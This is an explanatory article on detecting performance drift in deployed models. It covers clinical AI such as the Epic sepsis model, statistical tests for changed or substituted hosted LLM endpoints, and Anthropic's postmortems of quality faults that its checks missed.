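The sequential test also reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. After 1,000 cases at a 5% error rate, the gambler typically has less than a millionth of a dollar. If the error rate then doubles, the test needs about 950 cases to raise an alarm instead of 145. The CUSUM doesn't have this weakness because it never falls below zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A team that expects its model to decline after a good start may prefer the CUSUM, or may start a new sequential test at regular intervals and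 divide the 5% risk of a false alarm among the tests.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If labels will take two years, the bank may want a rough estimate of accuracy today. In the example from the first section, the model is 95% accurate on easy cases and 70% accurate on hard ones, and hard cases rise from 20% to 50% of applications.

The bank could estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. If the bank's model gives 95% confidence on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, and the two are now equally common, its average confidence is 82.5%, which is also its estimated accuracy. The estimate requires no new labels, but it assumes that the model is still calibrated on today's cases.

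Monitors can also use confidence to flag individual cases. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a method that signals low confidence in a clinical AI's output in real time. This could help a radiologist decide which results to recheck, if the confidence signal is reliable.

The bank could also reweight its old labelled cases to match the current mix. Suppose it tested the model on 800 easy cases, of which the model got 760 right, and 200 hard cases, of which it got 140 right. Each easy case now gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each hard case gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is then

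(760 × 0.625 + 140 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 82.5%.

Reweighting assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same, and that the old data include every kind of case the bank now receives. It also makes the estimate less precise. Because a few hard cases count for so much, these 1,000 cases give an estimate only about as precise as one from 640 unweighted cases.

Both methods fail under concept drift. Suppose the mix of applicants stays the same, but a recession cuts the model's accuracy on easy cases to 85%. The recession doesn't change the model's confidence on those cases, which stays at 95%. The old labelled cases date from before the recession, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't change either. Both methods still estimate overall accuracy at 90%, but it has fallen to 82%.

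Labelling a small random sample of recent cases avoids this problem. It assumes that the sample is random and the new labels are correct, but not that the world has stayed the same. The table compares the three methods and gives the range in which the results from about 95% of samples of 400 cases would fall.

| Situation | True accuracy | Average confidence | Reweighted old cases | Random sample of 400 |
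|---|---|---|---|---|
| At testing | 90% | 90% | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| Half of cases are hard | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 79% to 86% |
| Accuracy on easy cases falls | 82% | 90% | 90% | 78% to 86% |

Random sampling works best when the correct answers already exist but take effort to find. For example, radiologists can reread 400 scans. A bank can't find out today who will default next year, so its best option is probably to combine an early sign, such as missed payments, with an estimate of accuracy made without the correct answers, which it should treat as provisional.

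A team with a small labelling budget should spend part of it on a random sample, rather than labelling only the cases about which the model is least certain. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend research on prioritising uncertain cases for labelling because models often perform worst on them. But in the recession example the new errors are among the easy cases, where the model is most confident, so a team that labelled only uncertain cases would miss them.

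### The case for formal tests in digital health

Dolin and colleagues discuss selective labelling as part of a larger argument that hospitals should monitor AI with formal statistical tests. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. When hospitals do check performance, clinicians often do it by hand and at irregular intervals, and a decline may harm patients before they notice it.

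Dolin and colleagues call a method "statistically valid" if it gives explicit guarantees about its error rates under assumptions stated in advance and others can reproduce the result. They want hospitals to test first for a change in the data and then for a loss of performance. A performance test can check whether accuracy has dropped by more than a tolerated amount since launch, or whether it is below a fixed minimum. They also propose testing patients' characteristics together with whether each prediction was right. This could reveal that errors have become more common among patients over 75 even if improvements for other patients keep average accuracy steady.

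Dolin and colleagues prefer these tests to three alternatives. Models that continually update themselves need frequent labels, and each update gives auditors a different model to examine. Bayesian methods for detecting change depend on good prior estimates, which hospitals rarely have. Conformal prediction assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. They consider this assumption fragile in hospitals, where patients treated at the same time or place tend to resemble each other.

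That last objection applies at least as much to Dolin and colleagues' own proposal. They assume that patients within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. During an outbreak, 20 infected patients from one ward don't provide 20 independent pieces of evidence. They acknowledge that extending their framework to data linked over time is future work.

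The tests are also questionable because they assume that performance is still acceptable and raise an alarm only if the data contradict this. Suppose a hospital requires 85% accuracy, and the model is right on 40 of 50 newly labelled cases, or 80%. If its true accuracy were exactly 85%, chance alone would produce a result this poor about one time in five, so the test raises no alarm. But the result is hardly evidence that the model is good enough. When a model could harm patients, it would be safer to require evidence that its accuracy is above the minimum, and to collect more labels if the evidence is too weak to decide. The same statistical tests can do this with the hypotheses reversed.

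Ansari and colleagues' simulation raises a more basic problem. If treatment has changed the outcomes, a test with a guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate can still indicate with high confidence that a sound model has failed, because the guarantee covers random variation in the labels but not systematic errors. Dolin and colleagues discuss scarce labels at length but leave causal analysis to later work. Their case against irregular manual checks is convincing, and stating tolerances and error rates in advance takes a hospital little effort. But a hospital should probably work out how its alerts affect its labels before it chooses a test.

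### How the Epic sepsis model performed

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. A drop in healthier patients alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts, but not the number of alerts.

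The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the model had become less accurate or the patients had become sicker. Either way, the alerts were a problem for the nurses, because even correct alerts take time to answer. Counting alerts per day would have detected the change without labels.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

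The study contains no evidence that the model had ever worked better at Michigan, so the gap does not show a decline. All the data came from before the pandemic. Part of the difference came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

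The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

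Monitoring can easily fail to distinguish a model that has worsened from one that never worked at that hospital. If Michigan had used its own 2019 results as the baseline, a chart of the AUC would have stayed near 0.63 and raised no alarm. If it had used Epic's figures, the alarm would have gone off almost at once, and staff might have spent weeks looking for a recent change that didn't exist. Returning to an earlier version wouldn't have helped. A hospital needs to test a model on its own patients before launch, both to learn whether it works there and to set a baseline for detecting decline.

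### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on the same patients in four US health systems, covering 227,091 hospital encounters. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with between 0.65 and 0.84 for the original.

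The new version's published AUC probably overstates how well it will detect sepsis in practice, for two reasons. First, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that developers trained the new version on the Sepsis-3 definition, which the researchers also used to judge both versions. Second, the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore the new version's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. That removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, but hospitals still have to care for those patients.

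Performance varied between sites even after local tuning. To catch 60% of the remaining sepsis cases, Michigan would need to send alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need to send them at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. To catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts.

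The researchers collected data for one period after launch at each site, ranging from two months at Emory to about 17 months at Oregon Health & Science University. Their results give each health system a good baseline but don't show whether the model's accuracy lasts.

### A decline among US veterans

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard a decline can be to interpret. It examines a score that the Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The researchers recalculated the December scores of more than five million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020 and paired them with outcomes from the following March.

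Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this change came with 18,288 additional false positives. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores and associate the decline with the pandemic.

Most of the fall in precision seems to come from a drop in the share of veterans who had the outcome, from 3.76% to 2.97%. The program always flags the top tenth, so when fewer people go into hospital, more of those it flags will be false positives. In the first year, the flagged group contained about 48% of the veterans who later had the outcome. If that share had stayed the same, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced precision to about 14.4%. The researchers found almost the same figure, so the model had hardly become worse at picking out the patients most at risk.

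The timing also makes the pandemic an incomplete explanation of the decline. Most of the decline occurred between the December 2018 scores, which had a precision of 18.4%, and the December 2019 scores, which had a precision of 15.7%. The 90 days after December 2019 were mostly over before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals.

Kolla and colleagues found large shifts in 19 inputs, including telehealth use and hospital visits. They retrained the model without the inputs they had associated with drift, but performance declined just as much. That fits the arithmetic above, since removing inputs can't make a rarer outcome more common again. A team that tracks precision should therefore also chart the outcome rate and the share of all cases that the model catches.

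Monitoring a model's inputs may help operators decide when to update it. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a 2025 study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, used a monitor that needed no labels. The monitor detected shifts caused by changes in patients' demographics, hospital types, admission sources and laboratory tests. When the researchers updated their model in response to detected drift, its performance during the pandemic improved significantly. Accuracy checks don't replace input monitoring. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which included X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared, found that performance alone did not reliably show whether the inputs had changed.

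## How can a customer tell that a hosted language model has changed?

Suppose the bank's complaints department sends each letter to a hosted language model and asks whether it is urgent. The bank can't inspect the model, and the provider may not announce every change. Staff could measure accuracy by rereading a random sample of letters each month, but that takes time and would miss changes between samples. Researchers have developed tests that take less work, which a customer can run by sending requests to the model and analysing the responses.

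A customer who sent the same request every day and raised an alarm whenever the answer changed would get many false alarms, because an unchanged model can answer the same request in different ways.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

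P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is a setting that customers can often choose. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 60% and "routine" 40%. Two identical requests will then get different answers 48% of the time. At 0.1, the probability of "urgent" rises to about 98%, and the answers differ only about 3% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

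Even at a temperature of zero, a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which its chips add numbers. Because computers round the results, a different order can slightly change the score the model gives each possible next token. According to research by Thinking Machines Lab quoted in Willison (2025), nearly all hosted models behave this way mainly because server load, and hence batch size, varies. Providers may also send successive requests to different chips. These effects are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

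To tell whether a hosted model has changed, a customer has to compare many earlier responses with many recent ones and check whether they differ by more than the usual variation.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models were prompted to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

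GPT-4's average answer also shrank, from 638 characters to about four. The June version skipped the step-by-step reasoning and answered "composite" for nearly every number, which is right about half the time on such a test. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank by about three-quarters. Most of the fall in accuracy seems to have come from the June version not following an instruction that had helped the March version.

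Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that none of this showed a loss of capability, only a change in how GPT-4 responded to certain prompts. Their post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, on AI Snake Oil, also criticised the study for testing only prime numbers, since a model would score well by always guessing "prime" and badly by always guessing "composite". That criticism applied to an earlier version of the study; the figures above come from a later version that includes composite numbers, and 84% is far better than guessing would achieve.

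Their broader objection is stronger, because some of the measured errors came from how answers were formatted. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first, then work through the steps and correctly conclude that the number was prime. The researchers marked such answers wrong. They also counted code as successful only if it ran exactly as returned, so extra formatting could make a correct program fail.

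If a hosted model changes how it formats a program it writes, a person could fix the format in seconds, but a customer's automated system waiting to run the program could not. A format change can therefore disrupt that system as much as a loss of ability, though rewording the prompt is more likely to fix the format.

OpenAI had labelled these models as separate versions, so Chen and colleagues did not uncover a secret change. Detecting a secret change requires testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model under the same name.

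### Model equality testing

To detect a change, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of text from the endpoint with one from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. They measure the difference between the samples with maximum mean discrepancy, described earlier for comparing old and new loan applicants. They define the similarity of two answers as the number of positions at which they have the same token. For example, "We will reply on Monday" and "We will reply on Friday" match in four positions out of five, if each word is one token.

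In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models at a median rate of 77.4%. These included quantised versions, which store the model's parameters less precisely to save memory and money. The test also detected a model that the researchers had trained further on computer code, even though their prompts were passages from Wikipedia. The test was much worse at distinguishing a 16-bit version of a model from the 32-bit original.

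Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024. Nine companies ran these endpoints, which served four of Meta's Llama models. Llama models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the Llama model it claimed to serve as that model was from GPT-3.5 Turbo. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

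A large distance did not always mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, distance explained about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints. Some pairs produced very different text but had similar accuracy, often because both nearly always failed but in different ways.

This test did worse in a later study, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, it did no better than chance when a provider sent a fifth of requests to the quantised version. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's text from the quantised model's were right only about half the time. Asking a model for its name didn't help either, because a hidden instruction could often make it give the name of another company's model.

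### Log probability tracking

A single answer shows only which token the software drew. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. A value of 0 means certainty, −0.10 means about 90%, and −2.40 means about 9%. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how to detect changes from these values.

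1. Send the single character "x" and request one token of output.
2. Record the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Repeat this many times in each of two periods, because the values fluctuate.
4. Average each token's values within each period. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
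5. For each token, find the absolute difference between its two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic.
6. Put all the responses together, shuffle them, split them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate the statistic. The share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Here is an example with two tokens.

| Token | Average in first period | Average in second period | Absolute difference |
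|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| Second | −2.40 | −2.10 | 0.30 |
| Mean | | | 0.18 |

If only four of 1,000 shuffles give a difference of 0.18 or more, the p-value is 0.004, which is strong evidence of a change. If the values normally vary a lot between requests, many shuffles will reach 0.18, and the same difference will be weak evidence.

The first token's probability has fallen from roughly 90% to 85%. A customer who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 600 responses from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. A customer who also saw log probabilities could detect it with far fewer, because every response would include an estimate of the probability.

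Even a prompt unrelated to a model's task, such as the letter "x" sent to a model that sorts complaints, can reveal a change, because quantisation and further training typically alter parameters throughout a model and so affect its response to almost any input. The researchers tried 16 prompts of different lengths, and the longest did only slightly better than the shortest.

The method was tested on 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. Some versions were trained further, others had parameters removed, and the rest had random noise added. In the table, the AUC measures how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones, and the costs are for one round of requests an hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

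| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its lower cost. This method could detect changes as small as a single step of further training. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of training that uses fewer computing resources and changes a model much less. The largest of the five models had 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much larger models that many customers use.

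A customer can send one request an hour for $0.14 a year. Each test in the benchmark used ten responses from each model, which would take ten hours to collect at that rate. A customer who wants to detect a change sooner could send a hundred times as many requests for $14 a year.

A bigger obstacle is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many providers. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log probabilities.

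### Changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months, though some for only part of that time. For each endpoint, they compared successive windows of 24 responses. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The difference of 0.18 in the example would have been too small to report.

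They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for a year, or two for six months each.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
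| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Most of these numbers are too small to rank providers. Even if Hyperbolic's endpoints changed at the average rate, they would have about a one in five chance of showing no changes in 1.8 endpoint-years. The zero for OpenAI is more informative, because the average rate would have produced about six changes. Its endpoints were probably steadier than most, at least for large changes.

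No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the researchers wrote to several providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been trivial. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

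Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. The behaviour of a hosted open-weight model can change even though its published parameters don't, because each provider chooses its own hardware, software and level of precision. Most of the endpoints in the study probably served open-weight models, so the figure doesn't show that these models change more often than others.

The method can also miss changes. A provider might shorten its answers at busy times without affecting the first token. It could also recognise requests for "x" and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model, though customers might discover the inconsistency. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible there, though OpenAI's own service still allowed them.

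### When the endpoint returns only text

For endpoints that don't return log probabilities, a customer can look for prompts where the model's top two choices for the first token are nearly tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Suppose the two tokens have the same score, so each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. A small change to the model then raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to about 51%. But the score difference is divided by the temperature, so at 0.01 the share rises to more than 99%, and the customer can detect the change from a few responses.

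Finding border inputs takes little effort. A program sends many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those for which the first token of the response varies. This search found at least one border input for 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. The program records 50 responses to each of five border inputs as a baseline, then collects three responses to each at every later check. On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, this method had an AUC of 0.9 and cost about $2.20 a year. The best result from model equality testing was an AUC of 0.88, at a cost of $67.

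Chauvin and colleagues used this method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. That is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the difference isn't evidence that changes are becoming more common. One of the eight changes was at Hyperbolic, where log probability tracking had found none.

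Another of the eight matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who had pinned version 0.3 and not read the changelog would have had no warning. Chauvin argues in the blog post *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine if providers disclose them, so that customers can check their own uses.

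Border inputs differ from model to model, and a customer may need to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that avoids this by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Each check uses 800 short requests. The system converts the first token of each response into a list of numbers, then measures the distance between the current responses and the baseline. It combines the evidence from successive checks with a sequential test, much like the gambler's bets on the bank's error rate. After an alarm, the latest responses become the new baseline.

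In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the model version, the serving software, the precision or the temperature. Stability Monitor detected every change at the next check, except a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect. It raised no false alarms, though the trials were short.

The system also monitored several providers of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, it detected no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm. These alarms don't necessarily mean that DeepInfra was replacing the model every few hours, because a provider may spread requests over different kinds of hardware, and the mix can vary from one check to the next. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to distinguish a change from constant instability.

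Another provider, Parasail, explained one alarm. Stability Monitor had correctly detected a change there in December 2025, and Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### Is it the model it claims to be?

A customer who compares an endpoint only with its own past can't detect a substitution that happened before the first check. If the provider was already serving a cheaper model, the baseline comes from that model, and every later check will pass. To detect the substitution, the customer needs a trusted copy of the advertised model.

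In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to the provider's endpoint once each, and to a local copy of the model 100 times each. They score every answer by how unlikely its words are according to the local copy, then rank the endpoint's answer against the 100 local answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 in each tenth of the scale. If 30 of the endpoint's answers rank in the least likely tenth, the endpoint is probably serving a different model. Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

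The researchers tested the method by varying the share of answers that came from an altered model between 0% and 100%, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, and between 86% and 90% for models given a hidden instruction to ignore their safety rules. It was between 5% and 13% for 8-bit versions, little or no better than the 5% expected from false alarms alone.

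An alarm can have a trivial cause. In one of the researchers' comparisons, model equality testing flagged a Mistral model on a Hugging Face service in every trial, while the rank-based test rarely did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, model equality testing flagged the model in 21% of trials.

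Many providers add hidden instructions to a customer's request, which can change the wording of the answers even when the model stays the same. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses rather than the wording of its answers. Its program gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars with different names. It repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times and compares the choices with those of a trusted copy of the model. The copy can be remote, so a customer can also check whether a reseller's endpoint matches the original company's.

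AgentProv, model equality testing and the rank-based test each distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment. AgentProv gave fewer false alarms when the researchers added hidden instructions to five unchanged models, using three instructions for each. It wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases (7%), compared with ten (67%) for model equality testing and eight (53%) for the rank-based test. Even a single space as the hidden instruction caused model equality testing to give a false alarm for three of the five models. With only 15 cases, though, AgentProv's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 30%.

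The tests also disagreed about nine live endpoints. AgentProv accepted seven as genuine, the rank-based test two, and model equality testing one. Five of the nine endpoints reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests that the provider was adding hidden text. Model equality testing rejected all five, while AgentProv accepted four. Hidden text may explain the extra rejections, but nobody outside the providers knows which models were running.

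AgentProv tolerates hidden instructions, which helps it identify a model but can be a drawback when monitoring a service. If a provider adds an instruction to keep answers brief, the bank's complaints system may start leaving out the reason a letter is urgent. AgentProv may correctly report that the model is the same, but a test based on wording would be more likely to detect the change.

A test can also miss a substitution. In trials where a provider secretly served GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o, AgentProv detected the swap when 40% of requests went to GPT-4o, but not when half did. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on endpoints that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass does not prove an endpoint always serves the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

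### Harm and intent

None of these tests can establish by itself that a change is harmful, because they measure how much a model's outputs differ from a reference, and a better model's outputs would differ too. Together AI's redirect replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a newer 14-billion-parameter one, which may well have given many customers better answers while breaking prompts written for the old model. To find out whether a change made its service worse, the bank would have to rerun letters whose urgency its staff had already agreed on. If the old model was right on 276 of 300 letters and the new one is right on 273, the bank has no reason to think the service has become noticeably worse, even if the p-value for the change is very small.

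The provider's intent is even harder to infer from outputs. A provider may quantise a model to save money, but a failed machine, a software update or a misdirected request can also change the answers. Companies have found such unintended faults in their own products. Wang and colleagues say that a rejection by AgentProv does not prove substitution or misconduct, and recommend checking it against the provider's documented settings and other evidence.

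Better evidence of what a provider is running would have to come from the provider. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can produce a signed record of the software they run. A customer could use this record, rather than statistics, to check that the advertised model had handled a request. But providers would have to adopt the technology, and a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model has little reason to do so.

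## Why have AI companies' own checks missed changes in their products?

A provider can see a lot that its customers can't, including a model's parameters, the servers that run it and every recent change to either. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all released changes that made their products worse, and in most of the published cases users noticed before the company understood the problem.

Companies notice failed requests much faster than worse answers. On 16 June 2026, requests to Anthropic's Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the failure rate reached about 10%. The company announced an investigation six minutes after the failures began, according to its status page, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). But when some of Claude's answers got worse on 5 August 2025, the servers were still returning answers, so there were no errors to count. Anthropic took about three weeks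 to open an investigation.

Companies seldom write about faults that their tests caught before release. The published cases can therefore show how checks fail, but not how often.

### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Before fully releasing a change, staff run benchmarks and safety evaluations, make spot checks, and try the change on a small group. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that these checks missed in the same month.

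The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that the company was preparing to handle up to a million tokens of text at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unexpectedly sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own services by 16 September.

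Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so some people got a run of poor answers while most got none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

A different problem began on 25 August, when a faulty configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and now tests for unexpected characters before release.

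An earlier workaround had hidden the remaining fault. Claude's software narrows the choice of next token to the most probable candidates before drawing one. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

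The workaround had also hidden a fault in the fast, approximate method that finds the top candidates. That method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic saw the problem in its Haiku 3.5 model and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. After users reported problems with Opus 3, it rolled back the code there too, on 12 September. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back its code as a precaution. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

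Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark may still mark the final answer correct. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, that day's load-balancing change seemed so ordinary that nobody immediately connected the two. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

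### How a fault disappears into an average

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were, so suppose for illustration that normal answers are right 90% of the time and affected ones 60%. The last column below gives the number of answers a tester would need from before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Share of tested answers affected | Fall in average score | Answers needed from each period |
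|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points | About 250,000 |
| 16% | 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 points | About 740 |
| 100% (only the wrong servers tested) | 30 points | About 30 |

A benchmark of a few thousand questions would almost certainly miss the fault when it affected 0.8% of requests, but testing each group of servers separately would require only about 30 answers from each period. The calculation also assumes that the test questions pass through the same routing software as customers' requests. If engineers send the questions straight to a healthy server, the score won't fall, however many they ask. Anthropic's plan to test on live systems deals with that problem, but the company would still have to break the results down by type of server.

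### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The next set of faults was in Claude Code's harness. The model and the API worked normally throughout, so a customer who tested the API with the methods in the previous section would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes.

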